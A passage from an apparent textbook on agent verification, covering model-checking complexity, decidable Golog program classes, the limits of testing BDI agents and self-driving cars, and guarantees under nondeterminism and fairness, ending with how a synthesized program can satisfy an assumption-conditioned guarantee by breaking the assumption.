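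For a given agent, the computation needed depends on how the system is described. If the input is the whole graph, the search described above takes time roughly proportional to the number of states and arrows. But people usually describe a system by its components, and ten components with ten states each can have ten billion combined states. In *The Complexity of Model Checking Concurrent Programs against CTLK Specifications*, Lomuscio and Raimondi analyse checkers that work from such descriptions of multi-agent systems. Checking standard temporal properties is P-complete when the input is the graph and PSPACE-complete when it is a set of concurrent programs.

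These results concern the worst case. The table of possible transitions can grow exponentially with the number of agents, because every combination of their actions might have a different effect. According to *Modeling Concurrent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this growth never happens when people apply verification tools to existing systems of interest, most of which have simpler rules that don't require treating each combination separately.

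Designing an agent, given only the environment and the goal, is a different problem. The following table gives its complexity for an achievement goal, as reported by Laurence and colleagues and by Stewart in *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*. The environment has finitely many states, but its response to an action may depend on everything that has happened so far.

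| Limit on the length of runs | Environment's response to an action | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Short | depends only on the current state | in P |
| Short | depends on the history, one possible result | NP-complete |
| Short | depends on the history, several possible results | PSPACE-complete |
| Exponentially longer | depends on the history, several possible results | up to NEXPSPACE-complete |
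| None | depends on the history | undecidable |

NEXPSPACE allows an exponential amount of memory. Stewart's proof for the PSPACE-complete case needs an environment with only three states and two actions, so the difficulty comes from the histories, which multiply with every move, rather than from the number of states. Stewart also reports that verifying a given agent in this setting is PSPACE-complete, since the environment can still respond in many ways.

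Design can be easier if we consider only agents that choose their actions from the current state, without remembering how they got there. Such an agent is a table with one action per state. Laurence and colleagues show that this restriction moves the PSPACE-complete case of the problem to a class between NP and PSPACE. However, an agent with memory may be able to succeed where no agent of this kind can.

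Even when runs have no length limit, an agent that is sure to reach the goal from a given initial state will do so within some fixed number of actions, because each action has finitely many possible results. A program that considers every strategy for one action, then for two, and so on will therefore eventually discover that such an agent exists, but it will run for ever if none does. For maintenance goals, the search can instead discover that no agent will succeed, but it cannot confirm that one will.

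### Golog programs with infinitely many states

Golog theories can describe infinitely many objects, so a Golog program can have an infinite graph even if it doesn't count anything. Researchers pursuing two lines of work have found classes of programs that a computer can still check completely.

Claßen, Liebenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Decidable Verification of Non-Terminating Golog Programs*, start from a method that attaches formulas to a finite graph of the program's instructions. Their example is a robot that repeatedly chooses a room, collects the dirty dishes there and takes them to the kitchen, while people keep reporting more dirty dishes. To check whether a dish can be dirty throughout a run, the method first labels each point in the program with the formula "dish x is dirty in room y". It then uses regression to add the requirement that some next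 step leads to a state where the next point's formula is true, and repeats this until no formula changes. In this example the formulas never change. A dish can therefore be dirty throughout a run exactly when it is dirty at the start, since the robot may never choose that room.

In general, the procedure may never stop, either because no algorithm can always tell whether two first-order formulas are equivalent or because the formulas keep changing. Claßen and colleagues prove that it always stops under three restrictions:

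- **Formulas.** They may use only two variables, though they can reuse them, and fluents and actions have at most two arguments. A computer can always decide whether two such formulas are equivalent.
- **Effects of actions.** Successor state axioms must be either context-free or local-effect. In a context-free axiom, what an action does to a fluent doesn't depend on any other fact that can change. In a local-effect axiom, an action changes only facts about the objects it names, as when unlocking a particular door affects that door alone.
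- **Choice of objects.** The program may pick objects only from a finite list, so there are finitely many actions it could perform.

With context-free axioms, regressing a formula through the same action a second time adds nothing, because the conditions for the action's effects are the same as before. With local-effect axioms, each of the finitely many actions mentions only a few objects, so regression can produce only finitely many different formulas. In both cases, the formulas must eventually stop changing.

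Dropping any one of the restrictions makes verification undecidable. Without the first, a program's tests could contain any first-order sentence. Without either of the others, a Golog program can imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer with an unlimited tape, so verifying the program would mean solving the halting problem. A program that may pick any object can pick the next cell of the tape and pass it to an action. If picking is restricted but the axioms are not, an axiom can specify the next cell instead.

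The tree of unlimited thickness breaks these restrictions too. Its successor state axiom is not context-free, because the new thickness depends on the old one, and it is not local-effect, because *chop* doesn't have the new thickness as an argument. We could replace *chop* with actions that do, such as *chop*(7, 6), but then the program would have to pick from infinitely many numbers.

*Verifying ConGolog Programs on Bounded Situation Calculus Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2016) showed that programs that pick from infinitely many objects can still be checked automatically if the theory is bounded. A theory is bounded if there is some number b such that, in every situation the agent can reach, each fluent is true of at most b objects (or combinations of objects, if it has several arguments). The objects can differ from one situation to the next, so an infinite run can involve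 infinitely many of them. The dish robot's theory would be bounded if, for example, nobody could report another dish while ten were already waiting or on the robot.

Boundedness helps because it usually doesn't matter which particular objects are involved. If the program doesn't mention any of these dishes specifically, a state in which dishes 1 and 2 are dirty in the same room has the same future, apart from the names, as one in which dishes 7,001 and 7,002 are. With at most b entries in each fluent, there are only finitely many patterns of facts, ignoring names. The checker can keep one state for each pattern at each point in the program and redirect arrows to it. Merging all the positive thicknesses into "standing" created false runs, but merging these states doesn't, because every step from one of them has a matching step from the others.

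The program must also have a finite number of instructions. In ConGolog's original semantics, picking an object inserts its name into the remaining program, which can produce infinitely many programs. De Giacomo and colleagues store the chosen objects separately, so only finitely many remaining programs are possible. They exclude general recursion and the construct that starts unlimited concurrent copies of a program, because both need unlimited storage even without any data. For all other ConGolog programs over bounded theories, a computer can decide properties such as termination, safety and total correctness. Without boundedness, verification is undecidable even if the axioms describe the initial situation completely.

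The two classes overlap, but neither contains the other. Claßen and colleagues point out that their theories allow a fluent to be true of infinitely many objects at once. They add that the form of a theory's axioms shows whether it meets their restrictions, whereas it is undecidable in general whether a theory is bounded. Boundedness, however, places no special restrictions on the form of the successor state axioms.

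If we treat each remaining unit of thickness as an object, a bounded theory can describe a tree of at most ten units but not a tree of unlimited thickness, because no bound b limits the number of units. Treating the thickness as a single number doesn't help, since the theory would then need a fluent recording which number comes before which, and that fluent would be true of infinitely many pairs. The loop W is therefore outside both classes, although its proof by induction takes only a few lines.

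## What tests establish and what they leave open

Model checking requires a finite description of the agent and its environment, while testing requires only the program, somewhere to run it, and a way to tell success from failure. In both cases, the claim is that every run reaches the goal. One run that ends with the tree still standing disproves the claim. A run that ends with the tree down leaves open whether the other runs would succeed, so passed tests prove the claim only if together they cover every run.

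Even showing that a program fails an achievement goal is harder than it looks. If the agent is still chopping when the test ends, the next chop might have felled the tree. The tester can be sure of a failure only if the program has stopped or blocked, or has returned to an earlier state and can only repeat itself. In practice testers set a time limit, which replaces the goal with a stricter one. For a maintenance goal, such as keeping the shed undamaged, a single violation, such as a tree falling through the roof, shows that the program has failed.

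### Exhausting the runs

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra describes a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Each multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but testing all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right.

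Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly show that a mechanism is correct by looking only at its inputs and outputs, and that one must also consider its structure. He wrote that, as a corollary, program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

Taken out of that context, the remark is too strong. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, trying every input does prove a function correct if it has finitely many inputs, and any passed test shows the absence of bugs for the input tested. For an agent, the second point holds only if the input allows just one possible run. In the original example, a tree of thickness 5 allows only one run, so one test shows whether the program works for that thickness. If the axe can miss, the same tree allows infinitely many runs, and a test covers one of them.

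Now compare the tree program with one that gives up after 100 chops:

```
count := 0
repeat
    chop
    look
    count := count + 1
until the tree is down or count = 100
```

The two programs perform the same actions on every tree up to 100 units thick, so a tester who tries all hundred thicknesses sees both succeed every time. Testing them on a tree 101 units thick would reveal the difference between them, as would trying to prove that each achieves its goal.

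The earlier induction worked because one chop and one look returned the original program to its starting state, with a thinner tree. The counting program does not return to its starting state, because its count is now 1. The argument must therefore include the count, using the invariant that the thickness plus the count equals the initial thickness. If the loop ends because the count is 100, the remaining thickness is the initial thickness minus 100, which is 0 only if the tree was initially 100 units thick. The proof fails, but the attempt gives the exact condition under which the program works.

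*Dijkstra was only partially correct about testing* (2019) replies to the remark that testing is about showing what works, and compares the tester to a physicist who drops an apple and sees it fall. The physicist can generalise because there are good reasons to expect other apples to fall too. There are fewer such reasons with programs. A beam that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 60, but a program that fells a tree of thickness 100 might contain an instruction that goes wrong only at 60.

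A tester who reads the counting program will notice the number 100 and try a thicker tree. The tester is then starting to use the program's structure to choose tests, which raises the question of how many tests that structure requires.

### Counting the paths through a BDI program

Path coverage, a long-standing testing standard, requires at least one test for every path through the program. A program with a single "if" has two paths, but one with an unbounded loop has infinitely many, so testers who use this standard limit how many repetitions they test.

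Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, calculated the number of paths through a BDI program. These programs typically have several plans for each goal. In one of their examples, an agent can get home by train, bicycle or bus, and if it reaches the station and finds the trains delayed, it tries another plan. A goal-plan tree shows each goal with the plans that could achieve it below, only one of which has to succeed. Each plan's subgoals appear below the plan, which succeeds only if all its subgoals and actions do.

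We count paths by adding the numbers for alternatives and multiplying the numbers for steps in sequence. Take a tree in which every goal has two plans. Each plan at the bottom consists of one action, and every other plan has two subgoals, with an action before, between and after them. Suppose first that the agent never tries a second plan for a goal. A goal just above the bottom plans can then succeed in 2 ways. One layer up, each of a goal's two plans can succeed in 2 × 2 ways, so the goal can succeed in 8 ways. One layer further up, the number is 2 × 8 × 8 = 128.

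Now let the agent try its other plan when one fails. If each plan can succeed in *s* ways and fail in *f* ways, then

```
successful paths for the goal  =  2s + 2fs
failed paths for the goal      =  2f²
```

The term 2*s* counts runs where the chosen plan works, and 2*fs* counts runs where one plan fails and the other then works. The goal fails only if both plans fail, in either order. In the bottom layer, *s* = *f* = 1 because an action can succeed in one way and fail in one way, so the goal has 4 successful paths and 2 failed ones. A plan in the next layer up succeeds in 4 × 4 = 16 ways and fails in 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 ways, where each term counts the failures at one of its five steps. With these numbers, the formulas give 1,024 successful paths and 1,922 failed ones for the goal above it.

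| Layers of goals | Successful paths, no second attempts | Failed paths, no second attempts | Successful paths, with second attempts | Failed paths, with second attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 26 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 128 | 614 | 6.33 trillion | 18.2 trillion |

The tree with three layers has only 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions. Winikoff and Cranefield had expected agents to be hard to test, but not that failure handling would matter so much. When an action fails, failure handling lets the agent make further attempts instead of ending the run. The largest number of successful paths they report is about 3 × 10¹⁸⁴, for a tree with 627 actions.

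Failure handling also makes the agent far more reliable. In a three-layer tree with three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan, where each action independently fails 5 per cent of the time, the top goal fails in 72 per cent of runs without failure handling and in 0.81 per cent with it. Failed runs are therefore rare, but a great many different ones are possible, so a tester will have trouble reaching more than a few.

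These trees are artificially regular, so Winikoff and Cranefield also analysed one from an industrial system, a BDI application for managing business processes at the carmaker Daimler. The tree has 57 goals, and they found between 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰ successful paths through it, depending on whether they assumed one, two or four actions per plan. To check the counting method, they built two very small trees in JACK, a commercial BDI platform, and had the platform run through every combination of choices. This produced 6 and 162 paths, the same numbers they had calculated with the method.

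By comparison, an ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops can have at most about 7 billion paths, roughly a thousandth of the number of successful paths through the BDI tree with 62 actions. Most ordinary programs have far fewer paths than the maximum. Among those with seven statements, the maximum is 12 and the mean is 4.4. But the ordinary programs in this comparison can't try something else after an error, so part of the difference comes from failure recovery rather than from BDI programming as such.

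Winikoff and Cranefield conclude that it is not feasible to assure a whole BDI system by testing. Their conclusion assumes that path coverage is the right standard. It is an odd standard because it can require separate tests for paths whose differences don't matter, yet meeting it doesn't show that a program is correct. They illustrate the second problem with the one-line program x := x × x, which has a single path but infinitely many possible inputs.

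### Covering every branch

Winikoff (2016), in *How Testable are BDI Agents?*, repeated the analysis with a weaker standard. Branch coverage requires the tests to take every option at every choice point at least once, but not in every combination. The numbers fall dramatically:

| Actions in the BDI program | Plans per goal | Tests to cover every path | Tests to cover every branch | Tests to cover every branch of an ordinary program of the same size |
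|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 2 | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 78 | 62 |
| 363 | 3 | 3.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 2,961 | 363 |
| 776 | 2 | 9.1 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 808 | 776 |
| 627 | 3 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸⁵ | 4,767 | 627 |

Whether testing a BDI agent is feasible depends on the coverage standard. A standard that requires a few thousand tests is manageable. BDI programs are still harder to test than ordinary ones, especially when each goal has several plans. The tester must also be able to make actions fail on demand, because covering a single action takes one test in which it succeeds and one in which it fails.

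Software engineers generally regard branch coverage as a minimum, and the tree example illustrates why. One tree of thickness 2 covers every branch of the original loop, since *look* shows the tree standing once and down once. The agent in the previous section whose axe goes blunt after two chops passes this test but fails on a tree of thickness 3, even though its program has no untested branch. It fails because of how often it has already chopped. Winikoff argues that the history of interaction with the environment is more likely to affect an agent than to affect traditional software, which is a reason to prefer path coverage after all.

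Another way to judge a set of tests, called mutation testing, is to plant small faults in the program and count how many the tests detect. *A Behaviour-Driven Approach for Testing Requirements via User and System Stories* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff, 2023) uses it to grade tests derived from an agent's requirements. An earlier paper, *Testing Requirements via User and System Stories in Agent Systems* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and colleagues, 2022), tested an application against its requirements and found some that the application did not meet.

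### Bounding the failure rate

Coverage figures don't indicate how often a program will fail in use. Tests can support a claim about that if the tester picks the runs at random, in the same proportions as they will occur in use, and if the outcome of one run doesn't affect another. Suppose each run then fails with probability *p*. The probability that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is small if *p* is large. We can find the value of *p* for which it is exactly 5 per cent:

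```
(1 − p)^n  =  0.05
        p  =  1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  3/n
```

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This value of *p* is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate, meaning that a program that fails more often would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all *n* tests.

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.000998, or about one failure in 1,000 runs. Lowering it to one in a billion takes about 3 billion runs without a failure, or 95 years at one run per second. If one of the *n* runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*. If the programmer then repairs the fault, the result is a different program, so strictly speaking the count of runs starts again from zero.

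However large *n* is, 3/*n* is greater than 0, so tests of this kind never support the claim that every run succeeds. If one tree in 10,000 in a forest is more than 100 units thick, the counting program has a 74 per cent chance of felling 3,000 randomly chosen trees without a failure. The tester would then correctly report a failure rate below one in 1,000, even though the program fails on every tree more than 100 units thick.

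The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars, with miles in place of runs. In the United States, road accidents kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to do this. Showing that the cars are slightly safer than human drivers would take far more miles, in some cases hundreds of billions, because the two rates are so close. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety with respect to deaths and injuries.

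Choosing a more frequent event makes the task easier. In a message to a system safety mailing list, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and air bags will still prevent deaths in driverless cars. A million miles would then be enough, which a hundred cars could cover in a year. But inferring deaths from crashes assumes that driverless cars have the same mix of mild and severe crashes as human drivers.

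Another objection is that the calculation ignores everything known about the car before its first mile. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to the same list, argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, so we should ask how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. Suppose, for example, that an engineer first thinks the tree program is equally likely to be free of faults or to fail once in 1,000 runs. By Bayes' rule, 3,000 runs without a failure should raise the engineer's probability that it has no faults from 0.5 to 0.95. A more sceptical engineer who started at 0.1 should end at 0.69. The message acknowledges that the result depends on the starting point, and adds that strong claims remain hard to prove.

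### When use differs from testing

Thomas (2016) replied to Bishop that the million miles count only if the driverless cars face the same range of conditions as the human drivers, and with the same frequency. Every bound of this kind has the same limitation. Suppose the tester tries the counting program on 3,000 trees in a young plantation where nothing is thicker than 60 units, and the owner then takes it to an old forest where two trees in five are thicker than 100. The program fails on 40 per cent of the trees there. The bound of one failure in 1,000 was correct for the plantation but does not apply to the forest. Testing the program on 3 billion plantation trees would not have helped, because a larger sample reduces the error due to chance but not the error due to testing under different conditions.

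Tests can also be less independent than they seem. Felling 3,000 trees on one clear afternoon tests the agent's loop 3,000 times but its camera in only one kind of weather. If someone who wants the agent to fail can choose the tree, the proportion of thick trees in the forest no longer matters. If the agent behaves differently from one attempt to the next, as agents built on language models do, the tester also needs to repeat the same task several times.

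The induction for W covers the plantation and the old forest equally, as long as each chop removes a unit in both places.

### A proof that testing corrected

A test of the real agent involves the axe, the camera, the compiler and the weather, even if nobody has written axioms about them, so it can reveal problems that nobody thought to describe. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned readers about some of his code, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". *Dijkstra's Aircraft* (Brucker, 2016) questions the common view that verification is the ideal and testing is a necessary evil, accepted because full verification costs too much.

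Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, gives an example in which testing exposed gaps in a proof. A robot has to clear rubbish from a grid. It records how much rubbish it believes each square contains, and follows rules for exploring, picking up rubbish, carrying it to a bin and dropping it there.

Like the proof for W, Winikoff's proof uses a measure. Let *N* be the largest amount of rubbish in any square. The measure is the sum of the amounts in the robot's record, counting *N* + 1 for each square it hasn't examined, plus half of what it is carrying. Examining a square replaces *N* + 1 with at most *N*. Picking up *t* units subtracts *t* for the square and adds only *t*/2 for the load, and dropping the load removes that *t*/2. Moving leaves the measure unchanged, but the robot never moves twice in a row. The measure therefore keeps falling until it reaches 0, when the robot is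 carrying nothing and believes every square is clean.

Winikoff then wrote the program and ran it from various starting configurations, including some in which the robot's record was wrong. It failed in several ways:

- If the robot believed that a dirty square was clean, it never went there, and it finished with rubbish still on the grid.
- If it believed that a clean square was dirty, it went on trying to pick up rubbish that did not exist.
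- If a square contained more rubbish than the robot believed, picking it up could make the recorded amount negative. At −1 the robot recovered by luck, because the code happened to use −1 for "not yet examined", so it looked again. At −2 the robot could end up with no rule that it could follow.
- If the grid had no bins, the robot picked up some rubbish and had nowhere to take it.

The proof had assumed, without stating it, that there is at least one bin and that every entry in the robot's record of the squares is correct.

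Winikoff also used the example to examine how many tests are enough. A hundred random tests revealed only the unfinished cleaning and the endless picking up. A thousand, which took less than half a second, revealed all the kinds of error that come from a wrong record. To check that there were no others, Winikoff ran the program from every starting configuration of a 2 by 2 grid with at most 3 units of rubbish per square. These 35.84 million configurations took 44 minutes to run and revealed no further kinds of error. Winikoff then ran a similar check on an abstract model of the robot, which matched the proof more closely than the program did. With the two missing assumptions in place, the model produced no errors.

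Winikoff recommends this method for joining tests to proofs. Each comparison changes one thing. Random tests and full enumeration use the same program but differ in coverage. Enumerating the program and enumerating the model differ in what is run. Enumerating the model and proving a theorem about it differ in whether the grid size is limited. If two neighbouring steps disagree, the place to look is the one thing that changed between them. For instance, the model reported an error as soon as an amount became negative, while the program kept running, so the program did not match the model exactly.

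Winikoff does not think testing could replace proof, partly because testing each part of a task does not test the whole. Suppose a tester has checked separately that an agent can walk to a tree and that it can fell one. If the felling tests all began with a full battery, they don't show whether the agent can still fell a tree after a long walk. With proofs, one can show that the walk always ends in a state that meets the assumptions of the felling proof, and then combine the two into a proof about the whole task.

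Winikoff argues more broadly that researchers who verify agents have concentrated on too small a part of the problem. He cites a study by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie of roughly 1,100 accidental deaths up to 1992 in which computers played a part. Over 90 per cent involved faulty interaction between people and computers, 4 per cent involved physical faults, and no more than 3 per cent involved software errors. Proving that the code meets its specification would have prevented few of these deaths. But the figures are old and mostly involve systems operated by a person, so they may not be a good guide to agents that act without one. Winikoff concludes that formal verification should be one tool among several, with the amount and type of evidence depending on the risk, and that it should also cover the people around the system.

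A proof assistant would have caught some of the gaps in Winikoff's informal proof, but not all of them. It would have rejected the step in which the robot chooses a bin unless there was a proof that a bin exists. It would also have rejected the claim that picking up rubbish always lowers the measure, which is false where there is no rubbish. But it could have accepted a theorem that holds even when the robot wrongly believes a dirty square is clean, because the goal in the proof is about the robot's beliefs. It would also have missed the use of −1 for "not yet examined", which is in the code but not in the model. Winikoff partly anticipated the objection to an informal proof, saying that informal proofs are closer to common practice and that tools for checking formal proofs typically did not exist for agent programs in real languages. Jensen's machine-checked GOAL agent partly fills that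 gap in tools, although it too is a simplified version of the program that runs.

Another answer is to claim less, as Dennis and colleagues do, and prove only what the agent decides given its beliefs. Such a theorem stays true even if a belief about a square is wrong. Finding out how often the beliefs are wrong still takes tests with the real sensors.

Testing can miss an unstated assumption too. Jon Bentley and others had proved that binary search, a standard way to find an item in a sorted list, is correct. Many years later, Joshua Bloch received a bug report about his version, which was part of the Java library. The program adds the positions of the two ends of the range it is searching, and on a very long list the sum exceeds the largest integer the machine can represent. As Winikoff recounts, computers at the time of Bentley's proof did not have enough memory for a list of that length,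 so nobody could have run a test that exposed the error. Dijkstra had recommended stating such requirements openly, and for his own proof about a program that divides a number *a*, he specified exact arithmetic on integers from 0 to 2*a*.

The table below compares the three methods, using the examples from this and earlier sections.

| | Proof | Model checking | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim it can support** | Every run that the axioms allow reaches the goal, even if there are infinitely many | Every run of the model reaches the goal, or here is one that doesn't | These runs reached the goal; if they were a random sample, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n* |
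| **Assumptions** | The axioms are true of the real environment, the formal program matches the one that runs, and the proof checker is sound | The model includes every starting state and every response of the environment that matters, and the checker has no relevant faults | The tested runs resemble those in use, they are independent, and the tester can recognise a failure |
| **Cost** | Somebody, or a search procedure, has to find the invariant and the measure; Jensen needed about 1,100 lines for an agent with five actions | Grows with the number of states; Yang and Holvoet needed over seven hours for three robots with three deliveries each | Grows as the target failure rate shrinks; one in a billion takes 3 billion runs without a failure |
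| **Characteristic failure** | A valid proof from a false or unstated assumption, such as a grid with no bins | A fault just beyond the limits of the model, such as an axe that goes blunt on a tree thicker than any in it, or no answer because there are too many states | A fault in a case that nobody tried, such as a tree of thickness 101 |

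## Guarantees when actions and outside events are unpredictable

The proof that the loop fells every tree relied on the axiom that each chop removes a unit. If a chop can miss and leave the tree as it was, the loop no longer achieves its goal on every run, because all the chops in a run might miss. What we can still prove depends on what the domain theory assumes about misses.

### The agent's choices and the environment's

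A Golog program such as *chop* | *look* also has more than one possible run, but there the agent can choose which to follow. The claims about Golog programs in the earlier sections do not distinguish such choices from outcomes the agent cannot control. "Some run succeeds" is therefore true even of an agent that succeeds only if it happens never to miss. Total correctness requires every run to succeed, so a program can fail to meet it because of bad choices that the agent could have avoided.

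Modellers used to work around the problem. They could describe tossing a coin as two actions, *flipHead* and *flipTail*, but then they needed a further device to stop the agent from simply choosing heads. They could also follow an ordinary action with an outside event that settles the result, which takes a lot of bookkeeping. De Giacomo and Lespérance (2021), in *The Nondeterministic Situation Calculus*, give each action an extra argument for the environment's reaction. For the tree we can write

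```
Possag(chop, s)   =  thickness(s) ≥ 1

Poss(chop(e), s)  ≡  thickness(s) ≥ 1 ∧ (e = hit ∨ e = miss)

thickness(do(a, s)) = n  ≡
      (a = chop(hit) ∧ n = thickness(s) − 1)
    ∨ (a ≠ chop(hit) ∧ n = thickness(s))
```

When the agent performs *chop*, the environment's reaction completes it as *chop*(hit) or *chop*(miss). Each completed action has exactly one result, so successor state axioms and regression work as before. The theory must also entail that whenever the agent's action is possible, some reaction is possible too. Otherwise the environment could block an action by failing to react.

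This separation lets a formula express that there is an agent action that works for every reaction. Let a strategy f be a function that gives the agent's next action in each situation, or *stop*. De Giacomo and Lespérance define what it means for f to force the goal:

```
AgtCanForceBy(Goal, s, f)  =  ∀P ( Closed(P, f) → P(s) )

Closed(P, f) means that, for every situation s,

    if f(s) = stop and Goal(s), then P(s);

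    if f(s) = A ≠ stop and Possag(A, s)
       and ∀e ( Poss(A(e), s) → P(do(A(e), s)) ), then P(s).
```

As in the definition of δ\*, the quantifier ∀P picks out the smallest set that meets the conditions. That set contains the situations where f stops with the goal achieved, then those from which f's next action leads into the set whatever the reaction, and so on. If a strategy postpones the goal forever, its starting situation is not in the set. Treating the environment as hostile means only that the claim must hold for every combination of reactions, not that the environment has intentions.

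In one example, an agent starts at position 0 on a track and has to reach a given position further along. Each forward move takes it one or two positions, and it can't control which. Each backward move takes it exactly one. The agent can guarantee that it reaches the destination by moving forward until it reaches or passes it, then moving back once if it has passed it, because it can overshoot by at most one position.

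A second version of the definition applies to programs. The program (*forward* | *back*)\* ; (*position* = *destination*)? doesn't specify when to go forward or back. The definition lets the strategy make these choices to the agent's advantage, but the strategy must still work for every possible reaction. If each action has only one possible reaction, such a strategy exists exactly when the earlier claim ∃s *Do*(δ, S₀, s) holds.

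No strategy can force the tree down if chops can miss. Let P be the set of situations in which the tree is down. P meets the first condition because the goal is that the tree is down. It meets the second because every action the agent could take on a standing tree has a reaction that leaves it standing. The initial situation is not in P, so it is not in the smallest set, whatever f is.

### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

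Planning researchers have names for the guarantees that remain. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, distinguish three kinds of plan:

- A weak plan has some chance of success, meaning that at least one of its runs reaches the goal.
- A strong plan reaches the goal on every run. This is what *AgtCanForceBy* expresses.
- A strong cyclic plan may repeat itself, but it can always still finish from wherever it has got to, and whenever it finishes, the goal holds.

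*Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2023) illustrates the difference between weak and strong plans with a driving example. A car has to get from location 11 to location 13. Any drive may end in a flat tyre, which the agent can fix only where there is a spare. The short route goes through location 12, which has no spare, so it is only a weak plan because a flat there would strand the car. A longer route through 21, 31 and 22 is a strong plan because all three locations have spares.

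The tree-chopping loop with misses is strong cyclic but not strong. After any number of misses, the next few chops could still all hit, and the loop stops only when the tree is down. The short route to location 13 isn't even strong cyclic, since a stranded car cannot try again. *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (Traverso, 1999) gives an algorithm that returns a strong cyclic plan if one exists and otherwise terminates with failure.

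*Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) describes the same distinction in terms of fairness, the assumption that an outcome eventually occurs if it stays possible on repeated attempts. Strong plans must work even without this assumption, while strong cyclic plans can rely on it. In the tree example, thickness never increases, so a run that never finishes must get stuck at some thickness, where the agent chops infinitely often without a hit. Fairness rules this out, so every fair run fells the tree.

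### What fairness assumes

Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019) distinguish two definitions of fairness in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*. Under stochastic fairness, outcomes occur at random, with probabilities that nobody needs to know. Under state-action fairness, if the agent takes an action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome follows infinitely often.

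Either assumption is enough for the tree, but they come apart for goals that depend on the order of events. Suppose the goal is to toss three heads in a row, and the coin lands

heads, heads, tails, tails, heads, heads, tails, tails, …

forever. Whichever side is showing, the next toss gives heads infinitely often and tails infinitely often. The sequence therefore satisfies state-action fairness, yet it never contains three heads in a row. With random tosses, three heads in a row will turn up with probability 1. Aminof and colleagues argue that researchers overlooked this difference, and that several published algorithms are correct for stochastic fairness but not for the state-action fairness they were stated for.

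If we know the probability of a hit, we can also calculate how long the loop takes. Let each chop hit with probability *p*, independently of the others, and let *m* be the average number of chops needed to remove one unit. The agent always makes one chop, and with probability 1 − *p* it is then back where it started:

```
m  =  1 + (1 − p) × m,   so   m  =  1/p
```

A tree of thickness *n* therefore takes *n*/*p* chops on average. The probability that the first *k* chops at a unit all miss is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which shrinks towards 0 as *k* grows, so the loop succeeds with probability 1.

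For a tree of thickness 10 and *p* = 0.8, the average is 12.5 chops. The tree is still standing after 20 chops if fewer than 10 of them hit, which has probability

```
sum, for k = 0 to 9, of  C(20, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(20 − k)  ≈  0.00056
```

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* chops hit. That is about 0.06 per cent. After 30 chops it is down to about 4.5 in a billion, but it never reaches 0. The agent will almost certainly fell the tree eventually, but no deadline is certain.

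These figures assume that the chops are independent. Suppose one axe in five has a loose head and always misses, while the others always hit. An agent with a randomly chosen axe still has a 0.8 probability of hitting on its first chop, but in a fifth of the runs it chops forever without hitting. Neither kind of fairness holds for the loose axe.

Strong cyclic plans can also disappoint when there are infinitely many states. Suppose the tree grows by one unit whenever a chop misses, and only a third of chops hit. The loop is still strong cyclic, because enough hits in a row would fell a tree of any thickness. Let *x* be the probability that the tree ever becomes one unit thinner than it is now. Either the next chop hits, or it misses and the tree then has to lose two units:

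```
x  =  1/3 + (2/3) × x²
```

The solutions are 1/2 and 1, and 1/2 is the right one because the tree tends to get thicker. A tree of thickness 10 therefore has a (1/2)¹⁰ chance of ever falling, or about one in a thousand. State-action fairness doesn't exclude the failed runs, because the tree keeps growing in them and no thickness recurs infinitely often.

### Guarantees that depend on an assumption

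Fairness is one example of an environment assumption. A stronger one is that the axe never misses more than three times in a row. Each hit then takes at most four chops, so a tree of thickness 10 falls within 40. The guarantee has the form

*assumption* → *goal*

and is only as useful as the assumption is true. A later section covers how to monitor assumptions while the agent runs.

A guarantee that a program will achieve its goal if an assumption holds is also true when the assumption is false, so a program can satisfy the guarantee by making the assumption false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises to win a match if none of the players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. The danger is greatest in synthesis, where a computer constructs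 the program from the specification and may produce one that violates the assumption because that is easier than achieving the goal.

In the tree example, suppose we assume that the axe stays in one piece, but the agent can smash it on a rock. A program that smashes the axe and stops satisfies "if the axe stays in one piece, the tree comes down" on every run, because it always makes the assumption false. A proof of that formula would be valid even though the program never fells the tree.

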